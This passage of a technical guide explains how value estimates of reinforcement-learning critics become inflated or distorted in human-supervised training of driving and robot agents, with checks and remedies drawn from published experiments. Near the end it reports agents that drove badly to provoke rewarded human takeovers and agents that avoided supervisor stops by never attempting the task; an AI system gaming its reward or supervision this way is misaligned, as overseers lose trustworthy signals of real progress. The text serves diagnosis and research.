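| Best of several partial solutions to one problem identified, near the end, corrected for chance | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation with step-by-step changes in the reference value | about 0 | about 0.2 |

The standard critic looks reasonable on the success–failure test alone, but the step-by-step changes in its values were almost unrelated to the model's real progress (last row). All four tests used problems from the training set, so both critics may do worse on new ones.

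In these experiments, agents with more accurate critics performed better. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard critic had an explained variance of 0.45, and the model scored 43.5 per cent on average across five benchmarks. A small critic with labelled attempts reached 0.66 and 47.8 per cent, and a full-sized one 0.69 and 50.3 per cent. The order was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but it concerns how accurate the values were, not how high, and a rising value curve could come from an accurate or an inaccurate critic.

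Developers should also check which formula their program uses before comparing explained variance figures. Liang and colleagues calculate it from the variance of the errors, which ignores any constant offset. A critic whose values are all 0.3 too high can still score a perfect 1 with their formula, but not with the one Kazemnejad and colleagues use.

### Use a critic that the actor has not trained against

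An actor trained to maximise a critic's value estimates shifts towards actions that the critic overestimates. Scoring those actions with the same critic repeats the errors, so the values can be high because of them. A separate critic, trained from scratch on other data, is unlikely to have the same chance errors.

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that learned from a fixed set of recorded data. They saved policies during training, then estimated the true values by running the saved policy three times from each of 1,000 state–action pairs in the data. The critic used in training overestimated these values. Critics trained from scratch for the same policies, on separately collected data, did not show the same upward bias.

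However, the independent critics' squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behaviour in the data, because there were fewer relevant examples to learn from. An independent critic can therefore reveal that the training critic's values are too high, but it can't replace test episodes.

In human-in-the-loop training, the agent keeps collecting new data, which should correct its value estimates for some overrated actions once it tries them. Double Q-learning, which uses a second value estimate during training to limit overestimation, was designed for that setting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish that setting from their own, in which the actor repeatedly exploits the same errors because no new data arrive. Training with a human supervisor falls between the two, because the agent collects new data but the supervisor may override the actions whose results would have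 corrected the critic.

This check requires training a new critic on takeovers and agent-driven steps from a session that the main run never used. The new critic starts from random weights and learns to evaluate the saved agent, whose policy stays frozen. TD3's two critics don't count as independent because they learn from the same batches and targets. If the main critic assigns much higher values to the agent's current actions than the new critic does on the same states, the actor has probably learned to exploit the main critic's errors.

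For Proxy Value Propagation, the two critics should at least give the margin the same sign at takeovers that neither was trained on. Agreement doesn't show that the values track driving quality, because both critics learn from the same kind of labels. Separate data can expose errors that come from chance or from optimizing the actor for high values. An error built into the training target appears in every critic trained on it, and the developer can find it only by comparing the values with how the agent drives on its own.

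## Recognise values inflated by the learning rule

Many training targets use the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to make them too high. This error, called *maximisation bias*, arises with or without a human supervisor. Suppose a state offers four actions, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the four estimates is then 1.03 on average. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its target, so the target is about 1 too high on average, even though the errors themselves average zero.

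The errors don't have to be normal or independent to inflate the highest estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) considers a state in which all m actions have the same true value. It proves that if the errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C, whatever their source, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For four actions and C = 1, that is 0.58.

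A driving agent has no list of four actions to compare, but training the actor to maximise the critic's output has a similar effect.

### How the error spreads and grows

TD learning passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose there are no rewards, the discount factor is 0.99, and every state has four actions with fresh errors of the same size. One step back, the target is too high by 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.02. The excess is 2.03 two steps back and about 9.7 ten steps back, and it approaches 102. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit would be only about 9. Real inflation is usually smaller because repeated updates average out some of the noise. Consistent with this effect of the discount factor, *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (Chau, 2022) found that values for a simulated robot that sorts objects into bins diverged at very high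 discount factors unless the program used Double Q-learning, a remedy described below.

A second feedback loop comes from generalisation. If the network represents two consecutive states similarly, raising an action's value in the first also raises it in the second, which raises the target for the first. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) shows that when a program replays a single step repeatedly, this growth stops at a finite limit set by the reward and the discount factor. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and two states that the network can't distinguish, the value settles at 100, where Q = 1 + 0.99Q. If a program gives +1 for success but omits the *done* factor, and the state stored after the episode resembles the last one, the value of the final action can climb towards 100 instead of stopping at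 1.

Inflation misleads the actor only when it differs between actions, as *ADDQ* (2025) stresses. Suppose braking has a true value of 0.6 and accelerating 0.4. If the critic overestimates braking by 0.05 and accelerating by 0.5, the actor will accelerate.

### What happened on Atari

In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values of DQN agents with the returns the agents actually earned. The values were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the inflation was extreme, and the agents' scores fell when the inflation began.

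The timing alone doesn't prove that the inflation caused the fall, but a small change to the program provides better evidence. DQN's target network both chooses the next action and scores it. In *Double DQN*, the current network chooses the action and the target network scores it. With all other settings unchanged, the values came much closer to the true returns, and training on the two games became far more stable. The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. But the score in Centipede fell from 8,309 to 4,139, and DQN had already played Pong almost perfectly despite slightly overestimating its values.

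More generally, values can also grow without limit when training combines a network that generalises between states, targets that contain the critic's own predictions, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Sutton and Barto call this combination the *deadly triad*. A critic trained from a replay buffer with human takeovers meets all three conditions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with an older example. Two states have estimated values w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the program updates only the first state, which leads to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so each update moves w further from 0. With a step size of 0.1, w grows from 1 to over 11,000 in 100 updates. Removing the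 reward, as Proxy Value Propagation does, therefore doesn't prevent values from growing without limit.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. They called any value beyond that limit *soft divergence*. It occurred in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning, 33 per cent with a version that reduced maximisation bias but took its next values from the network it was updating, and about 10 per cent with double Q-learning, which also used a separate target network. Values often passed a million and later fell back below 100, and none became too large for the program to represent.

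Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, but some of their agents reached values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, which suggests that the critic ranked the actions roughly correctly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a different account of these results. It describes soft divergence as a temporary rise of more than 10 per cent and reports it in most DQN runs. The original paper uses the limit of 100, and its figure of 61 per cent is for Q-learning without DQN's target network.

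In the same Atari experiments, drawing steps with large TD errors more often raised the rate of soft divergence from 52 to 77 per cent for Q-learning, and from 2 to 23 per cent for Double Q-learning. This is a reason to watch how a program draws its batches. Proxy Value Propagation splits its batches evenly between human and agent steps, so at a takeover rate of 5 per cent it draws each human step 19 times as often as each agent step. The Atari figures don't carry over directly, because this split doesn't select steps by their error, but it does move the batches further from what the agent would experience alone.

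### Many updates on little data

Human data are scarce, so programs reuse them heavily. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case. They collected 1,000 random steps on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those steps before collecting more. The value estimates diverged, and with more updates the agent took longer to start learning and earned lower returns afterwards.

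The values were far too high even for the steps in the buffer. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted critic would be accurate on the data it had seen. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the critic first overrates actions missing from the data, and that momentum in the optimiser then keeps pushing the values up. When they kept the actor close to the recorded actions, the values grew much less, which supports this explanation. The agents could still learn after the values had diverged, but only slowly.

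Training with a human supervisor can reuse each human step many times. In the MetaDrive experiment with keyboard control, 40,000 updates with 50 human steps each make 2 million draws from a buffer that held 14,600 human steps by the end. On average, the program used each step about 137 times, and the earliest far more often. Robot training can involve more reuse. Wang and Wang report that HIL-SERL needed 100,000 training steps to reach its best result on a simulated peg-insertion task. If 128 steps of every batch came from 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the program would use each demonstration step 6,400 times. New corrections would reduce this figure, and new data from the agent should make divergence less likely than in the 1,000-step experiment. But Hussing and colleagues also saw values diverge during normal training of a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per new step, at unpredictable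 times and not only at the start.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, looked for an early warning of runaway values. They trained SAC on a simulated walking robot with unusually wide critics and four updates per step. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss passed 100 million or whose average value passed 1 million in size. The 64 runs differed only in their seeds, and the guard stopped 31 of them within 80,000 steps. The researchers measured how fast the logarithm of the average value grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In pairs of runs, the guard stopped the faster-growing one first in 78 per cent of cases, and in 98 per cent on a four-legged robot. The growth rate gave a warning long before the guard's threshold did, because values in the runs it later stopped typically still had to grow more than a hundredfold after step 15,000.

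Early growth in the values is a warning sign of divergence, not a measure of agent quality. Its correlation with a run's best return was only 0.14. With TD3, on which Proxy Value Propagation builds, early growth predicted the stops no better than chance. The problem also did not occur in any of the 24 runs with critics of ordinary width, even at 16 updates per step, although those runs lasted only 40,000 steps. A developer with a small critic and one update per step therefore has less reason to worry, but should still plot the values on both a linear and a logarithmic scale.

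### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy for maximisation bias is to choose the action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. If the second set in the four-action example has independent errors, the chosen action's estimated value averages 0 instead of 1.03. Double DQN only partly achieves this independence, because its target network is an older copy of the current network and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions on different batches and used each to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved game scores in 47.

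Separating the two functions, with no shared layers, reduced the values further and often made them too low. This version's overall score was 23 per cent above that of Double DQN, compared with 31 per cent for the version with shared layers, so the agents with the least inflated values were not the best players. The method needs a fixed list of actions, so it would suit MiniGrid but not steering.

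For continuous actions, TD3 and SAC train two critics and use the lower output in the target. If the program chooses among the four actions with the first critic and takes the lower of two independent scores, the average error drops from 1.03 to −0.13. If the critics make identical errors, it stays at 1.03. Real critics learn from the same batches, so the result usually lies between the two. The values of Hussing and colleagues' agents diverged even though the agents used the lower of two critics, so this remedy is not enough when data is heavily reused.

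Taking the lower of two critics' scores can also make values too low. For an action chosen without regard to the critics' errors, the lower of two independent scores averages −0.56. According to *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025), this pessimism can make the agent explore too little. On a simulated hopping task, Hussing and colleagues got better results with a single critic after normalising its network, but a single critic was unstable in some other environments.

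ReF-HIL, a robot training method from Luo and colleagues, uses the lower of two critics' estimates and corrects values that are too low or too high. Its value shaping adds a penalty only when the value of a reference action falls below an estimate learned from successful human experience, so values can still rise above that estimate. To counter overestimation, the supervisor can mark states from which the robot can't recover, and the method then trains the values there directly towards the return of a failed attempt.

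Conservative penalties, such as the one in Conservative Q-Learning, are useful when the data cover only some of the possible actions, but they may make the agent avoid good actions that nobody has demonstrated. Luo and colleagues built a related constraint that gives every action outside a learned neighbourhood of human actions a lower value than the reference action. On cable routing, it raised the success rate by 18.3 percentage points. On gear assembly, the robot did better without it, succeeding in all 60 attempts instead of 57 and taking about half as long. The difference in success is small, but the difference in time suggests that the constraint hindered the robot.

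Normalisation limits the numbers inside the network. Hussing and colleagues divided the output of the critic's last hidden layer by its length, so that only the final layer could set the scale of the values. This stopped the divergence in their 1,000-step experiment. Weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularisation, only reduced it. Layer normalisation, a more widely used technique, rescales the outputs of each layer. When Bu and colleagues added it to their wide critics, the guard stopped none of 32 runs, down from 17 of 32 without layer normalisation. But in the 15 pairs of runs where the guard stopped neither version, the agents with layer normalisation were much worse, with a median return of 85 compared with 252 without it.

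*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that layer normalisation doesn't necessarily remove overestimation either. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from many steps, needs extra care with small replay buffers. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports poor results with a small buffer on a simulated four-legged runner. It also reports that using the wrong statistics in one part of the update increased the average and spread of the value errors.

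A program can also rely less on its own predictions. In the 2018 Atari experiments, Q-learning diverged softly in 94 per cent of runs when it used a prediction after one step, and in 21 per cent when it added up ten real rewards first. Wang and Wang train their critic on the full recorded return, so no maximum enters the target. Their robot reached 99 per cent success at inserting a USB plug after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100 per cent. They also changed the actor and have not yet tested the critic separately, so the result doesn't show how much the recorded returns contributed. Recorded returns also vary more than TD targets, and they reflect whatever the human did later in the episode.

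Some inflation is deliberate. Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus to the reward at takeovers to encourage the robot to explore what the human did. With one critic, TD learning would spread the bonus to earlier states, and the researchers describe the resulting over-optimism as catastrophic. They therefore train a task critic without the bonus, and an optimistic critic whose target is

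reward + bonus + γ × the task critic's next value

The bonus then raises values only at takeovers. The optimistic critic trains the actor, but developers should plot the task critic's values to judge progress.

### Bounded labels limit the size of values, not their order

The +1 and −1 labels that Peng and colleagues use limit the values at takeovers and correct an overrated action if the supervisor overrides it, but most actions never receive a label. For example, far from any takeover, the exact value of staying in the lane might be 0.4 and that of drifting towards another car 0.2. If the critic's errors are −0.1 and +0.3, its outputs are 0.3 and 0.5, so the actor will drift even though both outputs are well within the limits. In a state with four equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the highest estimate is still 0.12 too high on average.

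Forcing the network's outputs into a fixed range doesn't correct how it ranks actions. If two actions have values of 1.1 and 1.3, any function that squeezes these into the range from −1 to 1 while preserving their order still ranks the second action higher. Cutting both values off at 1 makes them equal, so the critic can no longer distinguish the actions. Some critics predict probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns, which also limits their outputs. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) notes that these critics still overestimate, and combines two of them to reduce the bias.

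### Check the range

Developers can calculate the limits of the true values before training starts. With a single reward of 1 for success at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise, every true value lies between 0 and 1. If even the fastest possible success is 50 steps away, no true value exceeds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A value of 0.9 is then impossible, even though it is below 1. For a task with a reward at every step, the limits are

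lowest reward / (1 − γ) ≤ Q ≤ highest reward / (1 − γ)

Some versions of SAC add a bonus for random behaviour to the target, and the limits must then include it.

The check itself takes four steps.

1. Calculate the limits for the reward that the program actually uses, after any scaling.
2. At each checkpoint, score the fixed set of states with both the recorded actions and the actor's current actions.
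3. Log the lowest and highest values and the share outside the limits. During training, also keep a running maximum, because values can spike and recover between two checkpoints.
4. If values go well outside the limits and stay there, check the *done* factor and the reward scale first, then look at the number of updates per step.

A value of 1.02 may be a small approximation error, but repeated values of 1.5 are not. General-purpose guards are much too loose to catch this inflation. In one of Bu and colleagues' long runs, values grew past 1,000 and the agent ended with less than half its best return, but the guard never stopped the run because its threshold was a million.

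Some programs also use this check as a remedy. *B3C* (2025) caps each target at the highest return in the recorded data, or at a multiple of it. This keeps extreme values from spreading but also hides evidence of inflation, so the developer should log the targets before they are capped and the share of targets the cap changes.

Passing the check shows only that the values are possible. The invented values below are for a task with a single reward of 1 for success. The true values are 0.6 for action A and 0.4 for action B.

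| Critic | Value of A | Value of B | Passes the check | Actor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | A |
| Both values 0.7 too high | 1.30 | 1.10 | No | A |
| B overrated more than A | 0.65 | 0.90 | Yes | B |
| Both values too low | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes | B |

Two of the critics that pass the check would mislead the actor, and the only one that fails would still lead it to the better action. Wide limits weaken the check further. With a limit of 100, a critic can output 60 for an agent whose true value is 5 and still pass. When rewards come at every step, recorded returns give a tighter comparison. In Hussing and colleagues' tasks, with 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the average value should be about a tenth of the total reward in an episode, or near 60 for an agent that collects 600 points.

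The check also can't detect values inflated by a human rescuing the agent after its mistakes, since these can lie well within the limits. Liu and colleagues argue that Double DQN, TD3 and Conservative Q-Learning don't correct them.

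## Recognise values distorted by human takeovers

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block against the edge of its slot at a bad angle. The supervisor takes over, straightens the block and completes the insertion 30 steps after the bad push. The episode earns a reward of 1 for success, so with a discount factor of 0.98 the return from the push is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. If the arm would have recovered alone only one time in ten, and just as quickly, the push's value for the arm alone is about 0.05. A critic that outputs 0.55 is accurate for the arm with the supervisor's help, but it overestimates the value for the arm alone by a factor of ten.

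In their study of this problem in robot training, Liu and colleagues split an episode rescued by a human into normal, faulty and human steps. They argue that the final reward credits all three alike during training. How much credit the faulty steps get depends on the critic's target.

### How the credit reaches the mistake

HIL-SERL uses one-step TD learning, so the target for the push uses the value of the action the actor would choose in the next state and leaves out the value of the human's first action, which is about 0.56. If the actor would keep pushing, the target contains the low value of doing so. A critic with a separate entry for each state and action would therefore give the push no credit for the rescue.

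When a neural network estimates the values, an update that raises the value of the human action at a takeover can also raise the value of the agent action it overrode, because the two actions belong to the same state and are often similar. The buffer contains no outcome for the overridden action, so only similar actions from unsupervised steps can correct its value.

The push can also gain value for a good reason: once the actor has learned the human's recovery, the agent can get itself out of the same trouble, and the correct value of the push rises to 0.55. The change is even larger in Proxy Value Propagation. The last step before a takeover is equally bad whether or not the actor has learned from the human, but its exact value is −0.99 while the actor would still make the overridden move and up to 0.98 once it copies the human.

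Targets that use several recorded rewards, or the whole recorded return, pass on credit for the human's steps directly because the recording includes those steps. In the table, the ten-step return covers the push and nine human steps, after which the agent would succeed alone 90% of the time.

| How the critic learns | Value of the push | Correct value for the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD, separate entry for each action | 0.05 | 0.05 |
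| One-step TD, generalisation closes half the gap between the two actions | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| One-step TD, actor has learned the recovery | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ten-step return | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Full recorded return | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Wang and Wang deliberately use the full recorded return so that the critic credits corrections directly. They describe the critic's values as those of the average behaviour in the buffer, including the human's. An agent can learn well from such values. On two simulated assembly tasks, their best agents reached 99 per cent success after 0.32 and 0.38 hours, while HIL-SERL took 3.19 and 3.85 hours to reach 100 per cent.

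The values can still rank actions wrongly. Suppose the actor now proposes a sound action in the state where the agent once made the bad push. If the agent then succeeds without human help four times out of five and takes 50 steps, the action's value should be 0.8 × 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.29. The recorded push has a value of 0.55, so Wang and Wang's actor, which imitates whichever action has the higher value, would imitate the push.

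The same question arises for large robot models. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes RECAP, a training method that includes a value function and lets a model learn from its own experience and from human corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops and trains the value function on returns from complete runs. Each step subtracts 1 from the return and a failure subtracts 80 more, so the return is −30 if success is 30 steps away and −110 if failure is. The robots collect the new data on their own, so rescues don't inflate those returns. If a developer added human-corrected runs and kept the same target, a mistake followed by a rescue and success 30 steps later would be given a value of −30, when the correct value would be −102 if the robot had a one-in-ten chance of recovering alone.

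### Lower the values of faulty steps

PACT, the method of Liu and colleagues, tries to remove undeserved credit while training continues.

1. A separate network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. After a successful episode with a takeover, the program looks for a drop in progress of more than 0.045 within four steps. It treats the steps from there as faulty until progress rises three times in a row or the human takes over.
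3. At the first step of the takeover, it subtracts the value of the human action from that of the agent action. A positive difference becomes the penalty.
4. It lowers the targets of the faulty steps by a share of the penalty, from 5 per cent at the first step to 100 per cent at the last.
5. It also trains the actor directly towards the human action and away from the overridden one.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. The bias in the table is the critic's value minus the recorded return, averaged over the faulty steps in successful episodes that included takeovers.

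| Task | HIL-SERL bias | PACT bias | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 | 85% | 95% |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 | 73% | 90% |
| Pick up a toy banana | +0.019 | −0.107 | 67% | 95% |
| Move a toy aubergine to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 | 55% | 70% |
| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 | 10% | 62.5% |
| Average | +0.055 | −0.102 | 58.0% | 82.5% |

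PACT also reduced the average takeover rate from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent and the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of test episodes, but an average gap of 24.5 percentage points across five tasks is large.

On four of the five tasks, PACT's bias is larger in magnitude than HIL-SERL's, yet its agents perform better. This is partly because the recorded return includes the human's help. For the bad push, a perfectly accurate critic would have a bias of 0.05 − 0.55, or about −0.5, so a critic with a bias of −0.15 may still overestimate what the agent can achieve alone. Liu and colleagues use the return only as a diagnostic reference, since they could not measure the true values on a real robot.

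HIL-SERL's small positive bias is also hard to interpret. Suppose the human needed 60 steps to finish after a mistake, for a return of 0.30, but the current agent would recover and finish in 50. The correct value for the agent is then 0.36, so an accurate critic would have a bias of +0.06 when measured against the human's return. The comparison shows that PACT lowers the values of faulty steps, but not which critic estimates the agent's values more accurately.

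An experiment on the insertion task shows more clearly that the lower targets help. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in 60 per cent without the critic correction and in 80 per cent without the direct training of the actor. Liu and colleagues did not test whether lowering the values of randomly chosen steps would help as much.

PACT's penalty removes only some of the credit from a rescue, and it applies only when the critic prefers the agent's action. In the second row of the earlier table, the human action has a value of 0.56 and the agent action 0.31, so the penalty is zero, although the push has six times the value it should. The critic is sometimes right to prefer the agent's action, since the reference critic of Teegavarapu and colleagues also often rated the human action no higher than the agent's. In such cases, PACT lowers values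 that may have been correct.

When the penalty does apply, TD learning can add it up over several steps. If the penalty is 0.10 and the actor would repeat all ten faulty steps, the value of the first faulty step falls by about 0.30 in total. This may be one reason PACT's values end up below the recorded returns. Liu and colleagues say the correction suits systematic overestimation better than fine calibration.

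A simpler remedy is to reduce the reward slightly just before each takeover. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a robot to learn corrections to a fixed imitation policy. It subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that, for at most two takeovers per episode. Success earns a reward of 10, so the penalties remove at most 2 per cent of it. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, a step 30 steps before a success that needed a takeover still gets a return of about 4.

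Even so, the penalty helped on an easy peg-insertion task. The robot reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes with the penalty, but without it reached 92 per cent and still needed regular help when training stopped after 30 minutes. The penalty is probably large enough to change which of two similarly valued actions ranks higher, but far too small to make the value measure what the agent can do alone. Training directly on the human's corrections mattered more, since the robot reached only 20 per cent without it.

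### Let the agent continue alone

To check whether an agent's steps are getting credit for human rescues, a developer can plot the estimated values of the last few steps before takeovers as a separate curve. It is a warning sign if this curve rises towards the level of ordinary successful runs while the agent's success rate without help stays flat.

To confirm the problem, the developer can let the agent continue alone from those states. A simulator can reload them, and with a real robot someone can recreate them, for example by placing the block in the gripper at a bad angle. Suppose the critic outputs 0.5 and the agent succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 3 to 30 per cent for the success rate. If the only reward is 1 for success, the correct value can't exceed the chance of success, so 0.5 is too high. The test also identifies the harmless case, because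 an agent that has learned the recovery will pass it.

An easier check uses only the recorded episodes. The developer calculates the return from each step before a takeover twice, first as recorded and then with every rescue counted as a failure. For the bad push, this gives 0.55 and 0. The correct value usually lies between the two, and a critic whose estimates stay close to the higher figure is probably measuring the human and the agent together.

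### Agents that seek takeovers

Peng and colleagues first tried a reward of +1 for every step the human controlled, which taught the agent to drive badly so that the human would take over. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never needs help has a value of 0 under this reward. An agent that provokes a two-second takeover every ten seconds in MetaDrive has a value of 28.7 at the start of each takeover, and one that keeps the human driving forever has a value of 100.

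The critic's values may have been accurate, since a high value correctly predicted a lot of reward. Checking their range or comparing them with recorded returns would therefore not have revealed a problem.

A rising value is a warning sign if the takeover rate does not fall, especially if the agent keeps repeating mistakes the supervisor has corrected many times. The developer can calculate each episode's return with and without the takeover reward. If only the return that includes the takeover reward rises, the agent is getting better at collecting takeovers.

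The takeover bonus in Q-OIL would carry a similar risk with a single critic, because the critic's inputs are a state and an action and don't include who was in control. Once the actor copies a human action, the critic predicts the bonus for the agent as well, and the mistakes that led to the takeover also gain value. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, a 20-step takeover can add as much as 9.1 to the value of its first action, while the task's reward for success is only 1.

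Q-OIL's separate task critic prevents this build-up. Each human action can then gain at most 0.5, and the target for the step before the takeover contains no bonus.

Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the difference between using one critic and two on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal with help from an imperfect expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two, the values rose towards the goal and the agent learned an efficient route.

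They then tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks with a simulated supervisor. With two critics, the average success rate stayed stable across this range, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. This fits the arithmetic, since a bonus of 0.01 adds at most 0.18 over a 20-step takeover. Their main experiments used 0.025.

The bonus should fade slowly as takeovers become rarer, because the program draws its batches evenly from the whole buffer. If people control 30 per cent of the first 20,000 steps and 2 per cent of the next 80,000, steps with a bonus still make up 7.6 per cent of the buffer at the end. Some of the bonus also spreads to similar states through the network. A developer can measure this by comparing the two critics on steps that the agent controlled. Their targets are identical there, so a lasting gap suggests that the bonus has spread to those steps.

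### Late takeovers, poor corrections and missed errors

Proxy Value Propagation labels the steps when the supervisor holds the button, which may not be the steps when something went wrong. If a supervisor reacts half a second after the car starts to swerve, five steps of the swerve get no −1. If the agent is already steering back by then, its correction gets the −1 instead. Peng and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly account for human delay, whereas COACH does.

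Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, measured the effect of delayed interventions on a simulated lunar lander. A programmed supervisor stopped the episode when the agent's action was much worse than the best one. Agents trained as in RLIF, with a reward of −1 for each stop, landed successfully in 62 per cent of tests when the supervisor reacted at once. The rate was between 27 and 46 per cent with delays of 4 to 20 steps, with no clear trend, and 1 per cent with a delay of 32 steps. A second method, RIFT, also penalises the agent for departing from its starting policy, and its success rate was at least 99 per cent at every delay. The starting policy gives the agent another source of information about the task, so a late signal does less damage.

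Some mistakes occur long before anyone could notice them. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π∗0.6, gives the example of a robot that can't fit a portafilter into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. A penalty on the last three steps before a takeover would miss the bad grasp.

The human's action may also be poor. Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate what they want, and acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning. If a supervisor steers too far and then has to steer back, both movements get +1, and the first can reach an exact value of 0.99. Peng and colleagues suggest adding a cost for bad outcomes, such as crashes, and limiting the total cost during training. This would catch a correction that causes a crash but not one that only wastes time.

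Peng and colleagues treat steps without a takeover as agreeing with the human's preferences. If the supervisor misses an error, no label lowers its value, which then depends only on what follows.

Pronovost and colleagues also made their supervisor miss errors at random. When it missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop, RLIF's success rate fell from 66 to 20 per cent, while RIFT still reached 95 per cent. Random misses mostly weaken the signal. If the supervisor misses nine errors in ten, the expected penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.1 for every kind of error, so the order of the errors stays the same. But people are more likely to miss some kinds of error than others. A supervisor who notices 90 per cent of swerves but only 10 per cent of cars passed too closely teaches the critic penalties of −0.9 and −0.1, even if both errors are equally dangerous.

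| Problem | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeover | Values stay high through the mistake and drop only when the human takes control | Mark the start of the mistake in 20 recordings and measure the distance to the first label |
| Poor human action with a high label | Human actions have high values, but takeovers often end further from the goal than they began | Measure progress during each takeover with a quantity the critic did not learn from, such as distance to the goal |
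| Missed error | The takeover rate falls and the values rise, but the agent fails as often as before when alone | Ask a second person to review random clips without takeovers, with time to pause and replay |

The reviewer can watch a random sample of clips rather than everything. If 10 of 200 clips contain an error that the supervisor let through, the 95 per cent interval for the true share of such clips is about 3 to 9 per cent. Sorting the errors by type helps, because the critic can't learn from the labels about a type that appears in the clips but rarely among the takeovers.

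### Agents that avoid takeovers without doing the task

A critic that penalises takeovers can also give high values to an agent that achieves nothing. Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor stop the lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF agents learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT agents learned to land.

The same could happen in driving. Under RLIF's reward, a car parked safely at the roadside never causes a takeover and has a value of 0, the highest possible. With γ = 0.99, a car that drives well but needs help once every 1,000 steps has an average value of −0.1. The critic therefore ranks the parked car higher, which is correct for the reward it learned from.

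Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid. The expected number of times the supervisor stops the agent is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies with the fewest stops form one face of the solid. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, this face shrinks to a single point, the best policy. If the supervisor stops only one kind of bad action, the face is large and includes policies that never attempt the task.

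Avoiding stops gives the agent no reason to choose one policy on this face over another. Many algorithms, including SAC, add a bonus for random behaviour, and that bonus then determines which one the agent learns. RIFT instead favours policies close to the starting policy, so its results depend on how much information about the task that policy already contains. In one test, RIFT barely changed the success rate of a starting policy that had learned only from stops and succeeded about half the time. The researchers also prove that whenever the face contains more than one distinct pattern of behaviour, no fixed rule for choosing among them is best for every task.

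The supervisors in these experiments were all programs that stopped the episode without showing the agent what to do. A person who takes over also leaves examples of the finished task in the buffer, which should make complete avoidance less likely. The value curve still has the same weakness, because RLIF's reward does not depend on whether the agent finishes the task.

The warning sign is a value near its upper limit and a takeover rate near zero while more and more episodes time out. The developer can check for distortion by using the same critic to score two recordings, one in which the agent completes the task and one in which it stays safely idle. If the critic gives both recordings about the same value, a high value is not evidence of success. The problem also shows up in the autonomous success rate, as long as timeouts count as failures.

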